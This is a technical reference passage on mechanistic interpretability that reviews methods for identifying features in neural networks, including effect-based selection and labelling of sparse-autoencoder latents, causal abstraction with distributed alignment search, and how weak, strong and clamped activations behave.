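Here a_clean and a_patch are the latent's values on the two inputs, and the gradient comes from the run on "The teacher". Estimating the effects of all latents at once takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

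The estimate assumes that m keeps changing at its initial rate. In the example with one reader, the gradient of y is 0 at (0, 0), so the estimated effect of raising a₁ to 2 is 0, but the true effect is 1. At (2, 0), the estimated effect of removing a₁ is −2, but the true effect is −1. Averaging gradients along the path gives the right size in both cases. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most latents but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, presumably because more nonlinear steps follow them. The researchers therefore averaged gradients over ten steps.

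With latents chosen this way, fewer than 100 units explained most of the model's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. This comparison overstates how much the SAE's latents explain, because some of the units were error terms, which contain everything the SAE did not reconstruct at a given point. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

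The method is more convincing as a tool for editing. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They ranked latents by effect to narrow the list, but a person still had to judge which ones concerned gender. After they ablated those latents, the classifier's accuracy for profession on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%.

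Gradients also identify important latents much better than activity does. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) set ten latents to zero while asking Gemma 2 9B questions it could answer correctly. When these were the ten most active latents, the model still gave the exact answer to 91.8% of the questions. When the ten were chosen by activation times gradient instead, it did so for only 51.2%. Steering was much harder, as replacing influential latents with those from another question about the same passage produced that question's answer at most 8% of the time.

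### Input latents and output latents

A latent that reliably detects a word may be useless for making the model write it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures this difference with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens whose logits would rise most if the latent's direction were passed straight to the model's output layer, a technique known as the logit lens.

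The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear among these 20. The output score comes from an intervention. The researcher gives the model the neutral text "In my experience," and steers strongly with the latent, then finds the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and computes

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

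In Gemma-2-2B, a latent for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. A latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with the "hair" latent produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Steering with the "primary" latent did nothing until the steering was very strong, and then the model repeated "school". Among 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma models, few scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical of early layers, while high output scores were typical of late layers.

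A latent can affect the output even if its output score is low. The "primary" latent made the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", which is a sensible effect for a latent that represents the current word. The score didn't capture this effect because it is based on "primary" itself rather than on what usually follows. Latents in middle layers scored low on both measures, and many of them may also act through later layers in ways that the logit lens doesn't predict.

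The output score works well for steering towards a chosen word or topic. Arad and colleagues tested it on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had done poorly, and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. At two layers of Gemma-2-9B, this filter raised the benchmark scores from 0.293 and 0.387 in their own unfiltered rerun to 0.546 and 0.470, gains of about 86% and 21%. They describe a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the original AxBench results of 0.191 and 0.140. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents fell below the threshold. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

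Measuring effects may also fail to identify a single latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents closely aligned with a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and suggests jointly using latents that have split from one another. If several latents have the same effect, ranking them by effect will place them side by side without showing whether they are one feature.

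### Describing a latent by what it does

Researchers usually label a latent by showing a language model the texts that most activate the latent and asking what those texts have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) adds two methods based on outputs. VocabProj uses the logit lens to list the tokens that a latent's direction would promote or suppress. TokenChange sets the latent to a high value on 32 short texts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A separate language model then turns either list into a description.

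To test a description against inputs, they had a model write sentences that should activate the latent and others that should not, and compared the results. To test it against outputs, they steered with the latent and with two random ones, and asked a judge model which set of texts fitted the description, a choice it would get right a third of the time by guessing. For latents in the residual stream of Gemma-2, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions from activating texts, 56.5% with those from VocabProj and 54.9% with those from TokenChange. Descriptions from activating texts generally did better on the input test. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

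Inputs and effects can suggest quite different labels for the same latent. One latent was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about war. This is because the latent promotes the word "war" where a phrase such as "trade war" or "bidding war" would fit. Someone who saw only the activating texts or only the steered texts would associate the latent with business competition or military conflict, respectively.

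Other disagreements are harder to reconcile. The activating texts for one latent mentioned notable places, organizations and events, while its VocabProj description was about self-reflection and purpose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output descriptions for 100 latents. The two were similar for 41 latents and clearly unrelated for 13. For another 23, they described different but compatible aspects, and for the remaining 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. All the descriptions had passed both tests, so bad labels alone can't explain the unrelated pairs.

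Prompts built from output descriptions also activated 62% of the residual stream latents that had seemed permanently inactive, but only 9.1% of such latents in MLP layers. However, both methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may work poorly for latents that represent something like position in the text.

### Reading effects from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) look for effects with no obvious counterpart in words. They treat a latent as a pair of directions. The encoder direction determines what activates the latent, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream. They compare this pair with the model's weights in four ways.

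- Dot products between the encoder direction and the vectors for input tokens indicate which tokens should activate the latent.
- Dot products between the decoder direction and the vectors for output tokens indicate which tokens the latent should promote.
- Multiplying the decoder direction by the next layer's query weights shows how the latent changes what a position looks for in earlier text.
- Multiplying it by the key weights shows how the latent changes whether later positions attend to this one.

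None of this requires running the model. To check the predictions, Liu and Deng ablated latents and compared the effect of each with that of another latent that wrote an equally large vector at the same position. Ablating latents associated with a coherent set of tokens changed the relevant logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. The median effect on attention was at least 43 times that of the comparison latents for latents predicted to focus a position's attention, and at least nine times for those predicted to attract attention.

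About a quarter of latents in two Gemma models passed the test for a coherent set of output tokens. That share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set by hand, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same when they changed the cut-offs. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents in early layers mostly matched input tokens and those in late layers matched output tokens. Liu and Deng also found latents that had a precise effect on attention without matching any recognisable token. These latents, which a label based on promoted words would miss, are good candidates for internal variables like the program's counter discussed earlier.

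The weights show only direct effects, on the final logits or on attention in the next layer. A latent whose influence passes through several MLPs may appear to have little effect by all of these measures.

### Cost and stability

The methods differ greatly in cost.

| Method | Where effects enter | What it compares | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | Training | Output probabilities, sometimes later layers too | 2 to 3.5 times the training time |
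| CODEC | Training | Contributions to one output number | 4.1 hours for 50,000 images, before training the SAE |
| Gradient estimate | Selection | Estimated change in a chosen measure | Two runs and one backward pass per pair of inputs |
| Output score | Selection | Probability of expected tokens | One run per latent |
| TokenChange | Description | Changes in logits | A few runs per latent |
| Weight comparison | Description | Predicted direct effects | No runs of the model |

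End-to-end training can take far more computation than the table shows. Several ordinary SAEs can share one set of recorded activations, and the model only has to run up to the layer being studied. End-to-end training has to run the whole model for each SAE. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, collecting activations could take up to 48 times as much computation with end-to-end training.

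Training on effects doesn't make dictionaries more stable either. Braun and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds. Ordinary SAEs learned similar directions across seeds, but SAEs trained only on outputs learned quite different ones. This may be because several directions can lead to the same output, as in the example where two neurons raise the same logit, and the loss doesn't favour any one of them. Adding later layers to the loss made the SAEs about as stable as ordinary ones, whose latents are only partly reproducible.

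Melander and colleagues report that CODEC's results hardly changed with the random seed. However, they summed all modes that were clearly correlated with a class before comparing runs. When they varied other settings, the number of modes for "black widow" changed while their sum stayed much the same. The combined group of channels is evidently stable, but this doesn't show that any single mode is. Ordinary SAEs have a similar problem. Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens behaved much like one trained on 500 million on several functional tests, but that this didn't guarantee the two had learned the same latents.

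### A list of fixed directions

Most of these methods still rely on a list of fixed directions. Marks et al., Shu et al. and Arad et al. use effects to rank the latents of an ordinary SAE, and Gur-Arieh et al. use effects to label them. If the SAE has separate latents for Labradors and for other dogs, ranking can show that both matter and labeling can show that both promote the same words, but neither will produce a latent for dogs in general.

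End-to-end training can produce a feature missing from the dictionary because it changes the dictionary. But its loss depends on the reconstructed activation as a whole, so it doesn't measure whether a single latent has the same effect each time it is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines this question by comparing a latent's effects across contexts. End-to-end training also still requires the researcher to choose the dictionary's size and how heavily to penalize activity. CODEC uses directions in the space of contributions rather than activation space, but these also form a fixed list whose size the researcher sets.

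## Causal abstraction: a feature as a variable in an algorithm

Causal abstraction starts with an algorithm that might explain what a network does, rather than with a list of directions. The researcher then looks for parts of the network's activity that, when changed, affect the output as changing the algorithm's variables would. Each part that matches a variable in this way is a feature. Unlike the strict criterion, the algorithm also gives a reason to ignore some differences in downstream effects.

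### Causal models and interchange interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each one can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from those of others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its individual activations. A simple algorithm is one too. For example, psychologists ask children and animals to look at two pairs of objects and judge whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or both don't. An obvious algorithm for objects A₁ to A₄ is

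B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

With two circles followed by a square and a triangle, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the answer C is 0, or "no".

An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, called the base, but gives a chosen variable the value it has on another input, called the source. This is patching, applied to the algorithm as well as to the network. For example, if the source is a circle and a square followed by two circles, its answer is also "no". Giving B₁ its source value in the base run changes it to 0. B₂ is still 0, so the answer becomes "yes". Neither input gives that answer by itself, so a network can't pass the test by copying the answer from the source.

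Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define what it takes for a high-level model H to abstract a low-level model L. One map, τ, translates states of L into states of H, and another, ω, translates interventions. The condition is

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω covers

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same result as when we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. In the most useful version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of variables in the network. The groups can't overlap, but some of the network's variables may not belong to any group.

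### A network that checks whether two pairs match

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a small network that implements this algorithm. Its inputs are four numbers, and its first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so their sum, p, is the size of the difference within the first pair. Likewise, q = h₃ + h₄ is the difference within the second. The next layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output combines them:

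y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". If both pairs match, p and q are 0 and so is y. If only the second pair matches, with p = 3, then y = 3 − 2.97 = 0.03. If neither matches, the subtracted terms usually exceed |p − q|, so y is 0 again.

The original example uses only 0 and 1 as inputs, but the network also works if a circle is 1, a square is 2 and a triangle is 5. B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together. Take the same base as before (two circles, then a square and a triangle) and swap in h₁ and h₂ from various sources:

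| First pair in the source | (h₁, h₂) | B₁ | y after the swap | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, square | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.03 | No | No |
| Circle, square | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Circle, triangle | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Triangle, square | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Three different activations all count as B₁ = 0. The strict criterion would separate (0, 1) from (0, 4), because they produce different numbers in the next layer. If the second pair matched, these activations would also produce different outputs, 0.01 and 0.04. The algorithm gives both activations the same value because both outputs mean "no". Geiger and colleagues call this a value merge, and compare it to a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked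 at scarlet too.

This gives a rule for when weak and strong activations represent the same feature, at least for a given algorithm. But the rule holds only for activations that some input produces. The paper translates h₁ and h₂ into B₁ by checking whether they are equal, so the activation (1, 1) would count as a matching pair. But if the second pair matched too, the network would output 0.02, or "no". Interchange interventions never use (1, 1) because no input produces it.

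### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Researchers who trained a network on the matching task couldn't find separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂, but they did find the variables after rotating the activation space. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method they used, distributed alignment search (DAS). It has five steps:

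1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R, which changes the coordinates but keeps lengths and angles.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network continue.
4. Run the algorithm with the corresponding interchange intervention to get the correct answer, y*.
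5. Adjust R, but not the network, to minimize the average of −log p(y*), where p is the probability the network gives after the swap.

With k = 1, the swap has a simple form:

h′ = h_base + (u · h_source − u · h_base)u

where u is the learned direction. Take the toy network that classifies red and blue eggs and cubes, and suppose the algorithm has one variable for color and one for shape. The base is a red cube, (1, 1), and the source is a blue egg, (−1, −1). Swapping the color should give a blue cube. With u = (1, 0), h′ is (−1, 1), which the network does classify as a blue cube. With u = (0.6, 0.8), h′ is (−0.68, −1.24), which it classifies as a blue egg, so training would move u away from that direction.

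The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on new pairs of inputs after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A later version of DAS, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the size of the subspace. Each coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to mix in, and training moves the boundary between coordinates that belong to the variable and those that don't.

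### The algorithm supplies the inventory

DAS identifies features by their effects, but only relative to a proposed algorithm. In the toy network, an algorithm with variables for colour and shape passes the test perfectly, and so does one with a single four-valued variable for the kind of object. With k = 2, the swap replaces the whole activation, so the network always outputs the source's kind, as the single-variable algorithm requires. The test therefore can't distinguish between the two-feature and four-feature descriptions, and the number of features is fixed by the hypothesis before the test is run.

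This test still improves on probing, because a proposed variable can fail it even when a probe can read the information from the activations. But passing is weak evidence if the proposed algorithm only computes the answer and then outputs it, because any network that is a plain chain of layers will pass when a researcher swaps a layer's entire activation.

A variable that passes may also have parts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* describes two experiments in which DAS found perfect matches, one for whether two objects are equal and one for whether one word entails another. The subspace for entailment broke down into parts that represented the identities of the words, but the subspace for equality did not break down into the identities of the objects. An algorithm with one variable for "entails" therefore predicted the results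 of all the swaps correctly but left out the network's separate representations of the words.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations because researchers often assume that features are directions or flat subspaces. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such limit, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

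- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a flexible map can act as a lookup table. Each activation comes from only one input, so the map can assign it whatever values the algorithm's variables have on that input. After a swap, the map can turn the new combination of values into an activation that leads to the required answer.

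*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a smaller example, a circuit in which D₁ represents whether the first pair matches and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of this circuit separately computes whether the second pair matches. But we can define B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise, which always gives the right value. Under this recoding, the circuit implements the original algorithm. However, changing B₁ alone requires setting D₁ and rewiring D₂ to depend only on the second pair and the new value of B₁.

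Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such maps can be learned. They trained a three-layer network on the matching task and compared two kinds of map, rotations and an invertible neural network. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer encodes B₁ and B₂. With the invertible neural network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it also reached over 80% when the three-layer network had random weights. However, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map for an algorithm that first copies one object, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small.

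Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models. In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi, and Kristi gives something to somebody. The model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which represents the order of the names. They tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. A flexible map gave perfect accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size, even though these models can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Accuracy with rotations followed the model's performance much more closely.

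These results go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. If a random network passes, the map must supply most of the algorithm.

### Restricting the maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, but this assumes that networks represent features linearly, and some small recurrent networks have features that no linear map can isolate. Another option is to report accuracy alongside the complexity of the map. Researchers who use probes faced the same trade-off and never agreed on how to settle it, although control tasks like those of Hewitt and Liang can at least show how much a map is able to memorize.

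Testing on different kinds of input seems more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists for a given set of inputs, not that anyone can learn it from some of them and use it on the rest. A map that works for names it wasn't trained on is much better evidence than one that works for new sentences with the same names.

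*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but argues that such a network does implement the algorithm, in a minimal sense. The map gives real control, since a researcher can use it to produce every result the algorithm predicts. But the algorithm may not be a good explanation of the network, because we usually want to know what a network will do on inputs we haven't tried. Someone who really compares pairs of shapes by this algorithm should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. In support, the paper cites work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle variations on a task, such as a price in Turkish lira.

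According to this reply, identifying a feature partly involves prediction. A subspace counts as "same shape" if it also has the right value and effects for objects outside the original test. How far it has to generalize depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

### Dormant pathways

Even a swap along one direction can give misleading results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the swap may change the output by activating a dormant pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

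Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the input, but nothing downstream uses it. The second affects the output but is always 0. The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the whole activation with (1, 0) would have no effect on the output. But if we swap only along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), the formula for h′ gives (0, 1). Because this direction combines both numbers, the difference in the first number changes the second from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if we had changed a real feature.

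Makelov and colleagues conclude that it takes evidence beyond patching to show that a subspace is the one the network uses, not that patching subspaces is useless. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a patch isn't faulty just because it exploits parts of the activation that later layers ignore. Their argument, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, is that the direction in which earlier layers write a feature may not be perpendicular to what later layers ignore.

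A small change to the example supports Wu and colleagues' point. Suppose the network produces (1, 1) on some inputs and (−1, −1) on others, and later layers still use only the second number. The diagonal is now the direction in which the network represents the difference, even though the first number has no effect. The swap now gives (1, 1), which the network produces by itself, whereas in the original example it gave (0, 1), which never occurs. A component that later layers ignore therefore doesn't show that a result is an illusion, and it is more informative to check whether the pathway is active on ordinary inputs.

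### Parasite features

That check isn't always enough, because both directions may be active on ordinary inputs but be unrelated. *Parasite Features* describes a test in which a masculine subject should lead to a singular verb and a feminine subject to a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but a linear map still found a "feature" in Pythia-1B that passed as the variable behind it.

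Linear maps can do this more easily than rotations because they can read along one direction and write along another. A one-dimensional swap with a linear map has the form

h′ = h_base + (w · (h_source − h_base))v

where w · v must be 1. For a rotation, w and v are the same. Suppose that the first number in an activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that pushing the second number up favors plural verbs. With w = (1, 0.5) and v = (0, 2), going from (−1, 0) to a source of (1, 0) gives (−1, 4). The map has used gender to push the verb towards the plural, though the network itself never connects the two. *Parasite Features* proves that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output strongly enough. Under stricter conditions, a rotation will do.

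The more worrying case involves a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. One algorithm for two-digit addition records whether the last digits add up to more than 9, to determine whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a rotation followed by a linear map of just two dimensions succeeded.

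The researchers moved activations to different points in the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answers changed. Inputs with a carry were separated from inputs without one along one diagonal, but the answers changed by 10 along the perpendicular diagonal. When the researchers ablated the whole plane, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after ablating random planes. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, inputs with singular subjects and inputs with plural subjects each lay in the region that produced their own verb form.

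The small loss of accuracy is good evidence that the model hardly uses this plane for addition, though later layers could have compensated for the ablation. Llama might still have a carry variable, perhaps represented nonlinearly. But the result reveals a gap in a criterion based on swaps. A variable in an algorithm has causes as well as effects, and the network itself has to connect them. A swap can produce the right effects on every test pair even if the network doesn't make this connection, because the researcher's map supplies it.

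### More than one algorithm

Several algorithms can pass without any such trick. In the toy network, an algorithm that used colour and shape passed, and so did one that used kind of object. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites Méloux and colleagues (2025) as showing that many algorithms can align with the same network. Even when the algorithm is fixed, more than one map can align the same pair of models, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

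Some of this freedom is harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study cases where each variable of an algorithm has its own block of coordinates. They prove that recoding each block separately and then reordering the coordinates preserves every abstraction built on those blocks, while any other reversible recoding breaks at least one. In the matching network, we could replace h₁ and h₂ with h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ and still have a block for B₁. Replacing h₁ with h₁ + h₃ would mix the two pairs, so setting the block for B₁ to a fixed value would no longer have a fixed meaning. The stable units are therefore whole blocks, and it makes little sense to ask which coordinate within a block is the real feature. But the theorem takes the division into blocks as given.

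Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every network has one ideal explanation of its behaviour, given by its own internal computations. By their standard, an explanation is faithful if the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer closely match the real ones. This is useful because it excludes algorithms that reach the right outputs by different steps. But an algorithm whose variables are colour and shape doesn't predict any activation vector until someone specifies how the network encodes them, so someone must still choose a map between the variables and the activations.

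### Approximate matches and continuous variables

The exact condition is too strict for most trained networks, so Geiger and colleagues define a graded version. It requires choosing a measure of distance between the algorithm's state and the translated state of the network, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarize the distances, such as their average. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case that records only whether the answers agree.

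They illustrate this with a model that adds whole numbers and a simpler one that adds only multiples of ten. To compare the two, we round every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the full model gives 42, which rounds to 40, while the simpler one gives 10 + 20 = 30. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to more than 9, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, and the largest is 10. Whether the simpler model is close enough depends on which of these two measures is used and on the cut-off the researcher chooses.

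The variables can be continuous. If the matching network's inputs can be any real numbers, B₁ and B₂ no longer describe it exactly. With differences of p = 1 and q = 0.004, neither pair matches, so the answer should be "yes", but y is about 0.002, which means "no". The network gives the wrong answer whenever one difference is above zero but less than 1/199 of the other.

An algorithm whose variables are the sizes of the differences, instead of "same" and "different", has no such exceptions. It computes p and q and answers "yes" if |p − q| is at most 0.99(p + q). It also gives the right prediction for (1, 1), the activation that no input produces, because everything downstream depends only on the sum of h₁ and h₂. Both algorithms count as causal abstractions of the network, the binary one approximately and the continuous one exactly. A researcher who proposes a continuous variable doesn't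 have to divide its range but has to say what every value does, including for quantities that wrap around, such as months.

An algorithm that matches the network more closely doesn't always explain it better. If we say that the network compares "same" with "different", we can explain a wrong answer by saying that the network misrepresented a tiny difference as no difference. The exact algorithm has the exception built in, so nothing counts as a mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, in which a horse in poor light produced the same state as a dog. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that the simpler algorithm may be preferable if it predicts more about new cases or if the larger system treats the exceptions as errors to correct.

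## The same feature with different effects: strength and context

In the network that compares two pairs of shapes, the activations (0, 1) and (0, 4) counted as the same value because the proposed algorithm had only one value for "different". Without an algorithm that specifies which differences matter, we need another reason to treat a weak and a strong activation as the same feature. A similar problem arises when activations of the same strength have different effects in different texts.

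### Weak and strong activations

Researchers usually label a latent by its strongest activations, but its weaker activations can occur on quite different text. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a version of BERT that sorts news stories into four topics. One latent activated most strongly on phrases such as "nuclear weapons" and "atomic bombs", and more weakly on text about international conflict more broadly, including troops in Afghanistan and a threat from Pakistan. Another latent's strongest activations were on mentions of the Space Shuttle, while its weaker ones also included space probes, *Star Trek*, and the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

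Some of these weak activations may come from the SAE rather than the classifier. This SAE always uses exactly eight latents per token, so if six are enough to rebuild an activation, two more must still be active. But the pattern also appears in SAEs that penalize activation strength instead of fixing the number of active latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet and had another model score how well the texts that activated a latent matched its description. For four latents with simple descriptions, the scores were high for strong activations and lower for weaker ones. For example, a latent for trains, tunnels and bridges was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

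Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example of the concept the text is. The SAE might be failing to separate two features, or overlapping features might be interfering with each other. The feature's description might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths.

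### A threshold, a degree or several features

We could treat weak activations in three ways. We could ignore everything below a threshold, treat strength as the degree of a single property, or assign different ranges of strength to different features. Activating texts alone can't settle which is right, but effects might. Suppose we remove a latent from three texts in which it has different strengths, and record how far the logits for "war" and "nuclear" fall. In the simplest cases, the results would look like this:

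| Treatment | Strength 1 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Degree of one property | 0.5 and 0.25 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| Several features | 0.5 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 4 |

If a feature has a threshold, its effect is all or nothing. If its strength is a matter of degree, the effect grows as activation increases, but the ratio between the two logits stays the same. If several features share one direction, the ratio also changes.

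The easiest way to handle weak activations is to set those below a threshold to zero. Templeton and colleagues found that this made latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. They also note that the largest activations have the most influence on behaviour, so ignoring weak ones may have little effect. But later layers don't all use the same cut-off. The neuron max(0, x + y − 1) from the start of this reference outputs zero for x below 1 when y is 0, but has a positive output for any positive x when y is 1, so no fixed threshold on x would be right in both contexts.

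*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes two ways to interpret how strongly a feature activates. If the feature represents a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, a stronger activation can mean that the thing described is louder. Being the Golden Gate Bridge does not come in degrees, so the paper suggests that the strength of a feature like that reflects how much evidence the text gives for the bridge, or how prominent the bridge is in it. On either interpretation, weak and strong activations are instances of the same feature.

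The best evidence that one direction can carry several features comes from single neurons. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in several language models as they classified texts by topic. A neuron's values for each topic followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and in the neurons most active for a topic, the distributions for different topics often overlapped little. In Llama-3.2-3B, one neuron tended to take lower values for texts about world news and sport, middle values for science and technology, and higher values for business.

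Haider and colleagues then tried to make the models fail on one topic at a time. In GPT-2, they either set half of one layer's neurons to zero, or zeroed each of those neurons only when its value was within a range of 2.5 standard deviations around its average for the target topic. On articles in 14 categories, zeroing whole neurons lowered accuracy on the target category by 81 percentage points, and zeroing ranges lowered it by 78. Zeroing whole neurons also lowered accuracy on the other categories by 15.4 points, while zeroing ranges lowered it by only 1.5. Ranges were much less selective in Llama, where zeroing them lowered accuracy on other news topics by 48 points, compared with 66 for whole neurons. Haider and colleagues report a similar benefit for SAE latents.

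These results show that activation ranges are useful for targeting a topic, but not that the network uses them as separate features. Suppose a neuron is usually near 1 for sport and near 3 for business, and a later neuron doubles its value. Zeroing values between 2 and 4 will affect business texts but not sports texts, even though the later neuron doubles every value in the same way. To show that the network divides the range, we would need to find that raising a value from 1 to 3 changes the kind of effect as well as its size.

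Nobody has made this measurement for the nuclear weapons latent. The classifier labelled every example that Kerrigan and colleagues display for it as world news, whether the activation was strong or weak. If removing the latent always lowered the world news score in proportion to the latent's strength, strong and weak activations would differ only in degree for the classifier, even though people would describe the two ranges differently. Separating the ranges would be more useful in a model that writes text, since stories about troops and stories about warheads continue with different words.

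### Clamping far above the natural range

Clamping means holding a latent at a chosen value while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times the highest value they had seen it take. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, when asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it was an artificial intelligence without one. With the latent clamped, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

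Other latents also had effects that fitted their descriptions. Setting a latent for errors in code to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict what a faulty program would have printed without the fault. Templeton and colleagues consider results like these compelling evidence that their descriptions match how the model uses the latents. But no text could produce either setting, because the first is beyond the latent's range and an SAE latent is never negative.

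Setting a latent to a value outside its natural range can activate parts of the network that the latent normally doesn't affect. Suppose a latent is never stronger than 5 on real texts, and a later neuron computes max(0, x − 8), where x is the latent's strength. The neuron never responds to the latent on real texts, but clamping the latent to 50 gives the neuron a value of 42. The resulting change in the output is a real effect of the intervention, but it doesn't show what the latent does at strengths between 0 and 5.

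Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested how much this matters for a well-known latent in Gemma 2 2B. The latent tends to be active on the names of people, films and other entities the model knows little about. Earlier work had shown that steering with it makes the model decline to answer questions. Che and Li reproduced this result by adding a vector about twice as long as the activation, from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, which raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%.

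Setting the latent to a value near the top of its natural range, at the last token of the name only, raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to the much higher value that steering produces raised the share by 12 points. Steering at more tokens may explain part of the gap between 12 and 46 points. In the same kind of test, setting a direction for refusing instructions to its average value on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points. The small effect of the unknown-entity latent therefore isn't simply a weakness of the method.

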